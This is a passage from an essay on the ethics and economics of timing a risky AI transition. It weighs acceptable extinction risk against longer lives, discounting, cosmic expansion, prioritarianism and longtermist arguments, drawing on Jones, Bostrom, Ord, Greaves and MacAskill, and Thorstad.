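| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, each doubling of consumption is equally good. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, that value rises linearly with consumption and reaches ten within five years.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever η is. Jones says he made up both risk figures, yet switching from one to the other changes the model's result from 40 years of use to none. Nobody has a good enough estimate of the risk to decide whether to proceed based on this model.

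In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once when society adopts the AI, and success may also lower the death rate. Without AI, each year consumption grows by 2% and 1% of people die, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the largest one-off risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
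|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. With η at 2, a year of the average American's life already has six-sevenths of the highest value consumption could give it, so unlimited wealth would make each year only one-sixth better. But doubling life expectancy adds years, and Jones counts each one at full value apart from discounting. He describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive. He calls the size of this effect a surprise in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

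Bostrom's results also depend on AI lowering the death rate. If we put his death rates into Jones's formula, with η at 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk is 72%. If success brings the same growth but leaves the death rate at Bostrom's 2.5%, the acceptable risk falls to 5.6%. On these models, longer life therefore justifies almost all the risk that living people should accept, and a person who expects AI to make her rich but do little for her health should be very cautious.

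The weak point in Jones's argument is that he applies diminishing value to money but not to years. If birth rates are zero and ρ is 1%, his formula covers only people now alive, and the figures in the table stay the same. Applying Bostrom's curve, with γ at 0.26, to these people's total discounted welfare lowers the acceptable risk from 29% to about 22%, which is still more than four times the 4.9% for wealth alone.

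The discount rate cancels out in Jones's first model, because the extra consumption and the possible loss both affect every later year. In his second model, the effect of the rate depends on whether people live longer. Jones lowers the rate, after subtracting births, from 1% to −0.45%. With infinite consumption, η at 2 and an unchanged death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because society is risking a more valuable future for a limited gain. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the added years now count for much more. This fits Bostrom's finding that discounting lowers the risk people should accept for a longer life.

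The 91% figure also depends on population growth. The birth rate stays the same in Jones's model, so fewer deaths mean ever more people. In another of his examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long, which doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50% without discounting. But if a society kept its population constant, longer lives would mean fewer births. On the total view, the longer lives would then add no value in themselves, although the people living them would still benefit.

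Jones leaves out safety work, which he took up in a 2025 paper on spending. He also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the risk they would accept.

### Whether a very long life is worth having

Bostrom and Jones both assume that people would want the extra centuries if they were healthy and comfortable. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody should want to live forever. His example is a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who took an elixir and has been 42 for 300 years. She is bored and indifferent to everything, and refuses another dose.

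Williams thought people need desires that give them a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a piece of work or see a child grow up. If a person's character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust these desires. If it keeps changing, she may avoid boredom, but the person who enjoys the later centuries will have aims she doesn't share, and it's unclear why she should look forward to those centuries now.

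John Martin Fischer replied that people can enjoy many pleasures, such as music, food and friendship, again and again if they leave some time in between. Čapek's heroine was also the only person taking the elixir, so she outlived everyone she loved, whereas Bostrom imagines people living on with their friends and families. Someone who did tire of life could choose to stop living, as she did. And Williams was writing about eternal life rather than a life of 1,400 years.

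Even if he is right, and everyone loses interest in life 300 years after the transition, they could still expect about 270 worthwhile years after success. In Bostrom's basic model, this lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97% to 85% and, if the risk starts at 20%, lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 1.9 years. If they lost interest after only 100 years, the figures would be 59% and 5.5 years. Boredom therefore makes much difference only if it comes within about a lifetime.

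Parfit gave a different reason to care less about one's distant future. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that what matters in survival is psychological links, including memories, intentions and character traits. These links weaken over the years, and he thought a person could reasonably care less about her later self as they weaken. Jeff McMahan applied a similar idea to death in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On his account, how bad a death is depends partly on how closely the person who dies is tied to the one who would have lived the lost years. This explains why many people think it worse for a 20-year-old to die than for a newborn, who loses more years but has no plans for them.

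If a person's ties to her future self halve every 50 years, the effect is the same as a pure time preference of about 1.4% a year. The highest tolerable risk falls to about 62%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 20% becomes 1.6 years. The fairness argument against discounting other people's lives is weaker here, because she is discounting her own years. But at 500 she would be as closely tied to herself at 510 as we are to ourselves ten years from now, and would have just as strong an interest in reaching that age.

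The view that only people alive now count faces a difficulty if it gives full weight to the interests one of them will have at age 500. By then she may remember almost nothing of her present life and share few of its aims. If she still counts fully, it's hard to see why her great-grandchildren, who may know her and carry on her work, should count for nothing because they aren't born yet. If she counts for little because her ties to her present self are weak, the argument for speed loses many of the years it depends on.

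### Fair innings and the full cup

Some people think that a life of about 70 years is enough. According to the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which John Harris discussed in 1985, a person who dies at 30 misses years that others get, so in fairness a 30-year-old should have priority for treatment over an 80-year-old. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer too.

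The "full cup" view, as he calls it, is instead a claim about value, that life beyond about 70 adds little for the person living it, however long other people live. If so, the best delay would be considerably longer. Suppose a 30-year-old can now expect to live 36 of the 40 years until she is 70. A successful transition would raise that to about 39.4, so without better quality of life, the highest risk she should accept is about 9%. If life after success were twice as good, she could accept 54%. On this view, an 80-year-old would gain little from a longer life, but would also lose little if the transition failed.

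Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and a bleak outlook. If medicine restored people's health and they had much to look forward to, there would be no reason for their lives to lose value at 70. He cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People answering on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live, and a year later the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

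These answers are good evidence against the claim that old people have had enough of life. But they concern a single year, so they don't show whether anyone would want another thousand. They also create a problem for Bostrom's assumption that life after the transition would be at least twice as good. If a patient would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health, she values a year in excellent health at most 9% more than a year in her current health. The rest of the improvement would have to come from something other than medicine.

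### Who gains most from speed

The best date for the world's average person suits few actual people. Someone with only a few years left will probably die during a long delay, while a young person can wait for the risk to fall. The table uses Bostrom's timing rule without discounting and assumes that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Expected years left without the transition | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
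|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | none | none |
| 10 | 48% | none | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | none | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |

The rule assumes a constant death rate, so it understates how long the young can afford to wait.

People in pain or poverty also have more reason to hurry, because they give up less if the transition fails and gain more if it succeeds. Jones's first model shows this for income. With η at 2 and 10% growth, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, compared with less than 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average. Jones also warns, in SIEPR's article, that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, although his model implies that people as rich as they are should be especially careful.

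Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the younger populations of poor countries offset only part of that difference.

Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. This is separate from diminishing value. A rich man who has run out of cash may need $100 for a taxi as much as a poor man needs it for food, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man. Since the old, ill and poor tend to be worse off and to gain more from a faster transition, Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off probably makes the best date earlier.

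Changing how much each group counts can shift the best date by years. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with 10 years left to live and one with 60, and the starting risk is 50%. The best date is 4 months away for the old group and 12.7 years away for the young group. If both groups count equally, the best compromise is about 4.2 years away. Doubling the weight of the old shortens the wait to 2.4 years, and doubling the weight of the young lengthens it to 6.8.

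Which group should get the extra weight depends on what makes a life count as badly off. Bostrom considers several measures:

- **Years left.** The old are worse off because they will die soon, which favours speed.
- **Years already lived.** The young are worse off because they have had less life, which favours waiting.
- **Total lifespan.** Those who will die youngest are worse off. In rich countries, Bostrom thinks these may be people now around 80, since younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and older people have already outlived the average. This favours speed there, but high infant mortality makes the result unclear in poor countries.
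- **A full cup.** Anyone who may not reach 70 is badly off, which strongly favours waiting.

Bostrom rejects counting only the years a person has already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them reach 50, but there is only one dose. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old just because he has lived less so far, when both would otherwise die at the same age. Comparing total lifespans avoids this result, and it also explains why most people would save a dying child before a dying 80-year-old.

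Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without the transition, but many prioritarians would look instead at the lives people end up with. A failed transition would kill everyone at their present age, so the worst-off would include hundreds of millions of small children who had lived only a few years. That gives a prioritarian a strong reason to lower the risk first. She also has to count the nearly 5 million children under five who die each year while society waits. For most of them, vaccines, clean water and ordinary medical care would help sooner than any transition.

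## What a delay costs a very long future

People born long after the transition can lose out from a delay, even though they cannot die waiting for it. Their era may be shorter if it starts later, and it will never start if a disaster ends humanity during the wait. Anyone who gives full weight to these people has to set both losses against the safety gained by the delay.

### Lives lost per second

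In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom measures the lost time in lives. He considers the Virgo Supercluster, the huge collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes that it contains about 10^13 stars. His larger estimate supposes that people could live as computer simulations:

- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, and its surroundings add little.
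- One star could therefore support 10^25 simulated people, and the supercluster could support 10^38.

If each person lives for a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer, roughly the 10^29 that Bostrom reports.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated person could be conscious, or that anyone will ever build such computers. For them, Bostrom gives a figure that counts only biological humans. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. He prefers these figures to Milan Ćirković's much higher estimate of 10^46 lives a century. That estimate assumes that people could use everything now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

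By this measure, settling the supercluster one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. People who are not utilitarians can agree. They might value friendship, achievement and beauty as well as happiness, as long as they add up the good in different lives and do not give a life less weight because many other people are also doing well.

The estimate assumes that every second a star goes unused is lost for good. That is right if each star can support only so many people at once and will burn out on a fixed date. But a civilisation might be limited by its total stock of matter and energy instead, and might use most of it much later. It would then lose only the resources that burn up or move out of reach during the delay.

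### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom still ranks safety above speed, because a delay of years or decades is tiny compared with a future of billions of years. He claims that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the future would last T years, until a fixed end such as the burning out of the stars, and every year would be equally good. A society that goes ahead now survives with probability p and can expect p × T good years. If it waits D years and raises that probability to p′, it can expect p′ × (T − D). The two are equal when

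D = T × (p′ − p) / p′

If T is a billion years and the chance of survival rises from 90% to 91%, D is about 11 million years. If the chance rises from 99% to 100%, D is exactly 10 million. A gain of one percentage point offsets a longer delay when the starting chance is lower, so 10 million years is the minimum.

The figure depends on how long the future would last. The same rise from 90% to 91% is worth a delay of 11,000 years if the future lasts a million years, but only 11 years if it lasts a thousand.

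The answer is 11 million years whether the supercluster holds 10^38 people or 10^23, or whether 10 billion people stay on Earth for the whole billion years, because the population multiplies both sides of the comparison. Ranking safety above speed therefore doesn't require the estimates of lives lost per second. They matter only for comparing the long future with something outside it, such as the lives of people who would die during the delay.

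### Discounting and background risk

Now suppose that the future has no fixed end date, and would last equally long whenever it began. A delay then moves the future without shortening it. It costs something only because of pure time preference (ρ) and background risk (h0). After D years, the future keeps a fraction e^(−(ρ + h0)D) of its value. If V is its value at the moment it begins, waiting breaks even when

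p′ × e^(−(ρ + h0)D) × V = p × V

V cancels out, so the size of the future again makes no difference, and the break-even delay is

D = ln(p′/p) / (ρ + h0)

This formula and the figures below are not Bostrom's. They follow from the assumptions just given.

If a delay raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, ln(p′/p) is about 0.011. With no background risk, the break-even delay is 11 years when the discount rate ρ is 0.1% and 1.1 years when it is 1%. Someone who does not discount but faces a background risk of 0.1% a year should also accept a delay of at most 11 years. If the discount rate and the background risk are both 0.1%, the limit is 5.5 years.

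The break-even delay is the most that a given gain in safety is worth, which is different from the best time to wait. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, as before (r = 0.105), the best time to stop is when the risk has fallen to

(ρ + h0) / (ρ + h0 + r)

This rule is the same as the one for a person whose life after the transition would be infinitely good, except that it uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction instead of her yearly chance of death.

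| ρ + h0, per year | Break-even delay for a rise from 90% to 91% | Best wait from a 20% transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 months | none |
| 1% | 1.1 years | 7.9 years |
| 0.1% | 11 years | 29 years |
| 0.01% | 110 years | 51 years |
| One in a billion | 11 million years | 160 years |

A billion-year future with a fixed end belongs in the bottom row, since each year of delay loses a billionth of it. But even then the best wait is only 160 years, because by that point the remaining risk would be about one in 100 million. Safety work would probably stall long before that. So someone could be willing to wait millions of years to reduce the risk by one percentage point and still want the transition within a couple of centuries.

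With a realistic death rate and no discounting, the best wait for people now alive is 8.4 years. At a combined rate of 1%, the best wait for the long future is slightly shorter. Someone who cares about the whole future but discounts it at 1% may therefore want the transition as soon as someone who cares only about people now alive.

Bostrom remarks that some discounting of future goods would not change his conclusion that delay causes an enormous loss. He makes this remark before he turns to safety, and even for this conclusion, the discounting has to be extremely small. The Virgo Cluster, which contains many of the supercluster's galaxies, is about 50 million light years away, so nobody could settle it for at least 50 million years. At any constant ρ above about 0.00013% a year, 10^38 people living at that time would together count for less than the 8 billion alive today.

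Delay loses almost nothing only when the discount rate ρ and the background risk are both close to zero. A one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of 10 million years only if these two rates add up to about one in a billion a year. At a ρ of 1%, safety work that gains a point within a year still justifies the delay, but work that takes two years does not.

### Counting the risk of waiting

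Even if ρ is zero, any gain in safety from a delay has to be counted net of the background risk during it. If ten years of preparation raise the chance of surviving the transition from 90% to 91%, but the background risk is 0.1% a year, the overall chance of reaching the long future rises only to 90.09%, a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In a billion-year future with a fixed end, that small gain is still worth a delay of about a million years, so a ten-year delay hardly matters. But if the background risk is 0.2% a year, the overall chance falls to 89.2%, and waiting is worse than going ahead. Making the future longer can't change this, because it also increases the loss from a background catastrophe.

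Natural disasters probably contribute little to the background risk. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years. If natural disasters had a 0.01% chance of ending it each year, its chance of surviving that long would have been about one in ten trillion. Most of the risk during a wait must therefore come from things people have made, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

People can reduce dangers of that kind while they prepare. With ρ at zero, halving the background risk doubles the break-even delay. A society could therefore gain time for safety work by preventing nuclear war or detecting epidemics early, even if neither made the transition itself safer. If waiting instead increased international tension, the break-even delay would shrink.

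### Galaxies moving out of reach

A delay also puts resources out of reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. A spacecraft or a beam of light sent towards a distant enough galaxy will never arrive, because the space in between grows too quickly. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) defines the "affectable universe" as everything that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. It extends 16.5 billion light years in every direction and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

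The edge of the reachable universe moves inwards by about one light year each year, which puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That amounts to thousands of stars every second, but Ord puts the proportional loss at only one part in 5 billion a year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 50 million years would lose 1%. The loss would reach about 20% after a billion years and 80% after 10 billion. After roughly 150 billion years, our descendants could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

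Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that we should judge the galaxies lost to delay as a proportion of the total, so their loss does not call for a desperate rush into space. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people go on to build, by one part in 5 billion.

In the break-even formula, cosmic expansion acts like an additional discount rate of 0.00000002% a year. If expansion were the only loss from waiting, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% would justify a delay of up to about 55 million years. A ρ of 0.1% a year is five million times larger, so even at this low rate, a delay would lose far more of the future's value to discounting than to expansion.

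Leaving early also matters less than travelling fast. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation could send probes to every reachable galaxy. They estimate that the launches would take about as much energy as the sun gives off in six hours. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that builds copies of itself on arrival, along with the fuel to slow down. They consider fission-powered probes travelling at 50% of the speed of light, fusion-powered ones at 80% and antimatter-powered ones at 99%.

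The distance a probe can ever cover is proportional to its speed, if it keeps a constant speed, and the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of that distance. Probes at 80% of light speed could therefore reach about four times as many galaxies as probes at 50%. If fusion engines were the only way to reach the higher speed, they would be worth waiting billions of years for. Waiting could be less worthwhile if a rival civilisation took galaxies in the meantime. But Armstrong and Sandberg find that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now, and nobody has seen a sign of one. This is some evidence against nearby rivals.

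All these figures rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this model. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no such limit on how far people could travel, and so even less reason to hurry.

### Four ways to change the long future

A delay is only one way people today might alter the long future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws that future as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and the value of humanity's existence at each moment on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. He does not discount, and he assumes the value in different periods can be added.

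He then describes four simple changes to the curve. An *advancement* shifts it to the left, so that everything happens earlier. A *speed-up* squeezes it horizontally, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken them 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A *gain* raises the whole curve by a fixed amount, and an *enhancement* raises it by a fixed percentage.

The table gives the approximate effect of a small change of each kind. T is the length of the future, and v_now, v_end and v_avg are its value per year now, at the end and on average.

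| Change | Effect if the end date is fixed | Effect if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d years | (v_end − v_now) × d | −v_now × d |
| Speed-up by a fraction s | (v_end − v_avg) × s × T | −v_avg × s × T |
| Gain of g a year | g × T | g × T |
| Enhancement by a fraction e | e × v_avg × T | e × v_avg × T |

An advancement is the only one of these changes whose effect does not grow with T, the length of time humanity lasts. Bringing everything forward by a year replaces one present year with one final year, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. The other changes affect every year, so they matter more the longer humanity lasts.

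Lowering a near-term existential risk has the same effect on expected value as an enhancement. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the whole future is multiplied by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. Ord compares this with an advancement. If the future lasts a million years, most of them at a high plateau, advancing everything by a year would be worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since advancing civilisation by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

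Many improvements to the long future are also less permanent than they look, because somebody else would have made them later. Agriculture greatly increased the pace of progress, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started first probably brought the change forward rather than permanently altering the pace. Permanent effects are more likely when people save something irreplaceable or shape values that would otherwise become fixed for good. Preventing extinction meets this condition better than most things, since nobody can undo an extinction.

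A delay is the reverse of an advancement. If the end comes at a fixed time, a delay replaces years at the end with extra years like the present one. This fits Bostrom's estimate, in which each second of delay loses a second of a fully settled supercluster and adds a second of present life, which is negligible by comparison. Ord points out that Bostrom was considering a temporary advancement, which would bring forward humanity's growth to its full size but would not change the timing of the slow decline at the end, as the stars go out.

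### Advancing all progress by a year

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord applies the distinction between fixed and moving ends to the usual case for progress, which is that if life keeps getting better, reaching every stage a year sooner would be good. He argues that whether this is true depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose humanity has five years left, and welfare would be 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 5. If all progress were advanced by a year, humanity would start at 2, whereas a one-year delay would keep it at 1 for an extra year.

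| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Advance, fixed end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 20 |
| Advance, end moves | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | 14 |
| Delay, fixed end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 11 |
| Delay, end moves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

If an asteroid will strike at the end of the fifth year whatever people do, advancing progress replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 6. If humanity will instead destroy itself with a weapon that it invents at the end of the stage worth 5, advancing progress brings the weapon forward too, so people live through the same stages except the first. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears less music overall.

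The death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would end humanity's future at a fixed time, while nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decay of institutions would probably come sooner if everything else did. Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely, or that advancing progress is bad. He objects that historians and economists rarely consider these questions, because many of their models assume that progress goes on forever. In such a model, there is always a better year to bring forward, and no year is ever lost at the end. He finds this troublingly similar to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's returns come from the next investor's money.

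Suppose a transition has a 10% chance of killing everyone whenever it happens, and success leads to a long future that ends on a fixed date. Going a year sooner always gives up one year of present life and has a 90% chance of adding one year of the far better life that follows. Going sooner is therefore better if waiting does nothing for safety, but when the future is long, even a very small gain in safety makes waiting better.

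### Replies to the argument about progress

One reply is that the two kinds of end have different stakes. If the chance of a fixed end is q, advancing everything by a year changes expected value by q × v_end − v_now. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, the advancement is good as long as q is above 10%. With 10^38 people alive at the end and 8 billion now, q need only exceed about one in 10^28. The reply is therefore strong for anyone who trusts such numbers, but weak for anyone who expects the future to be only slightly better than the present, because q would then have to be close to 1.

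Advancing progress might also avoid some danger. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year for as long as it remains at its present stage, reaching the next stage a year sooner removes a year of that risk. Ord accepts that this could make an advancement good even if it also brings humanity's end forward. At this risk level, it would be good if the remaining future is worth more than a thousand years at the present level. But this argument applies only to dangers that depend on how long people spend at a stage, not to a weapon that is equally deadly whenever people invent it.

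Better technology could also lengthen the future by protecting humanity from natural disasters. Forethought's essay calls this idea intriguing but points out that there is little natural risk to remove, and that progress seems to have created larger risks. For example, the same century of science produced both telescopes that can find dangerous asteroids and the hydrogen bomb.

Someone who thinks the present is bad overall will draw a different conclusion from the table. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives, the first year has negative value, and skipping it raises the total even if the end comes a year earlier. This is a reason to want faster progress, though few of its defenders would put it that way.

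An impatient person can prefer faster progress even if it shortens the future, because she gives little weight to the years lost at the end. Ord finds this defence troubling, since it amounts to robbing later people to benefit earlier ones. It also abandons the original claim that progress makes the future better as a whole.

Other defenders of progress fear stagnation. If a society stopped advancing, its institutions could decay, its population could shrink, and it could become less able to survive a disaster. Forethought's essay does not challenge this argument, which concerns whether progress continues, not whether all of it arrives a year sooner. Someone could fully accept Ord's point and still think a permanent halt would be a disaster.

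Real policies rarely advance or delay everything together. A government can fund vaccines and leave weapons research alone. Ord is open to advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, but he notes that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts would be even worse than advancing everything. The argument may therefore support faster moral and institutional progress along with slower progress in some areas of science and technology. Delaying a dangerous transition while safety research continues is one example.

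## Whether the size of the future may decide the matter

For people born after the transition, the size of the future cancels out, because it multiplies both what a delay gains and what it loses. It no longer cancels out when we weigh those people against the 620 million who would die during a ten-year wait. If the future is big enough, even a slight gain in safety seems to outweigh those deaths.

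### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill defend a general version of this thought, which they call strong longtermism. They argue that in a wide range of decisions, the best options are among those with the best expected effects on the future more than 100, or even 1,000, years from now, and that earlier effects do little more than break ties.

They begin with the number of people still to come. If humanity has a 1% chance of lasting the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion people living each century, the expected number of future people is 10^15. If people settled just 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems for a billion years, there would be 10^24 future people.

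They then assume that a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives, which rules out pure time preference.

The remaining premise is that people can improve the distant future in ways they can foresee. Most effects of an action fade or become impossible to trace, so Greaves and MacAskill look for conditions that tend to last once they come about. Extinction and survival are two such conditions, so changing the odds between them matters for as long as the future lasts. The values that people build into a superintelligent AI might also last.

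Given these premises, the far future can matter as much as this century even if it is hard to influence. A 1% chance of a billion years amounts to 10 million expected years, 100,000 times the length of the coming century. If an action does 1/100,000 as much good in an average later year as in an average year of this century, it does as much expected good after this century as during it.

Thornley's *Summary* gives cost estimates from the 2021 version of their paper, which treats 10^24 future people as the lowest reasonable estimate. By these estimates, spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction in the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. This would save about 200 million expected lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for the best charities that help people now. But the comparison depends on the 10^24 figure. With 10^14 future people, the number implied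 by a 0.1% chance of a billion years on Earth, the same $100 would save about 0.018 expected lives, slightly fewer than the charities do.

A safer transition is a much better trade-off than that. If 10^15 people are expected to live, cutting the transition risk from 10% to 5% adds about 56 trillion expected lives, or 90,000 for each person who would die during the ten-year wait.

Thorstad (2021) suggests in *The scope of longtermism* that the far future settles fewer choices than many longtermists suppose, and Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism covers a small set of risks and choice situations. But even if the far future settles very few choices, the timing of a transition that might kill everyone would be one of them.

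### A future that stays dangerous

The figure of 90,000 lives depends on humanity having some chance of lasting a billion years. If humanity instead faces the same risk of extinction every year after a successful transition, the expected length of its future in years is one divided by that risk. At 0.1% a year, that is only 1,000 years.

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds ten expected years of civilisation, or about 82 billion years of life at today's population. The same increase adds some 3.3 billion expected years for people now alive, who have about 40 years left each. The future still counts for 25 times as much as the present generation, which is a large advantage but not an astronomical one.

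Longer lives reduce it further. If people now alive could live 1,400 years after the transition, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would reduce that to about 580 years. With a constant population, 48 billion of the 82 billion years would then belong to people already alive.

The table applies the same reasoning to the ten-year wait that cuts the transition risk from 10% to 5%. It assumes a constant population, equally good years throughout and the same yearly risk of extinction during the wait as afterwards.

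| Yearly risk of extinction | Expected length of the future after success | Years of life gained by waiting | Most that those who die waiting could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 45 billion | 50 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 410 billion | 340 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 4.1 trillion | 720 billion |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 410 trillion | 820 billion |

The last column is an upper limit because it leaves out the people who would replace the 620 million. On the total view, these newborns make up for some or all of the loss.

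At 0.1% a year, the two sides are nearly equal, so the size of the future does not decide the matter. At 0.01%, waiting gains almost six times as much as it could lose. Waiting can be favored even by someone who doubts that the risk will fall that far. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% and a 90% chance that it stays at 0.1%, the expected gain is about twice the loss.

### Why a high risk can weaken the case for safety

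Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that under many assumptions, greater danger to humanity makes reducing that danger less valuable. People who think humanity is in great danger usually conclude instead that reducing the danger is extremely valuable.

His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points at the higher risk and by only 0.01 points at the lower one. But if humanity survives this century, the expected future is 200 times as long at the lower risk. The two effects cancel exactly, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century in both cases.

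If people instead remove a fixed number of percentage points of risk, a high risk makes their work less valuable. Removing one point is worth 500 years when the risk is 0.2% a century but only five years when it is 20%.

If the risk is high, reducing it has limited value even when the future keeps getting better. *High risk, low reward* includes a case in which the tenth century is 100 times as good as the present one and the hundredth is 10,000 times as good. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 centuries like ours, while at 0.2% the same cut is worth almost 50,000. The value at high risk also stays small if today's work makes every later century safer. With a 20% risk, lowering the risk in all centuries by a tenth is worth five-ninths of one century.

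The pessimist's best reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. The table assumes a risk of 20% a century until the danger passes, and shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like ours.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
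|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

(These are risks per century. A risk of 0.1% a year is nearly 10% a century.)

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who has that chance every day this year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

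A great transition is more like the weekend, because its main danger comes once. But for the size of the future to decide the matter, the risk afterwards must also be very low. Thorstad is sceptical of the usual reasons for expecting this. If new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous. Greater wisdom might help, but it is hard to say how much. For example, a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5% of the world's people, and the pessimist needs a much larger change.

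Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As in Jones's models, richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry pessimists most, such as engineered plagues and rogue AI, come from technology.

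One reason for optimism, which Thorstad deliberately leaves out, is that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. This may be the most important case for the timing of an AI transition. It would make the future long, though a long future under one ruler might not be good.

The reply I find strongest from Thorstad's critics concerns confidence.

 

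A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year implies that humanity's chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10^434, and nobody knows enough about the future to be that sure of extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. The same essay mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, mostly because of the 10,000 years expected at the lower risk.

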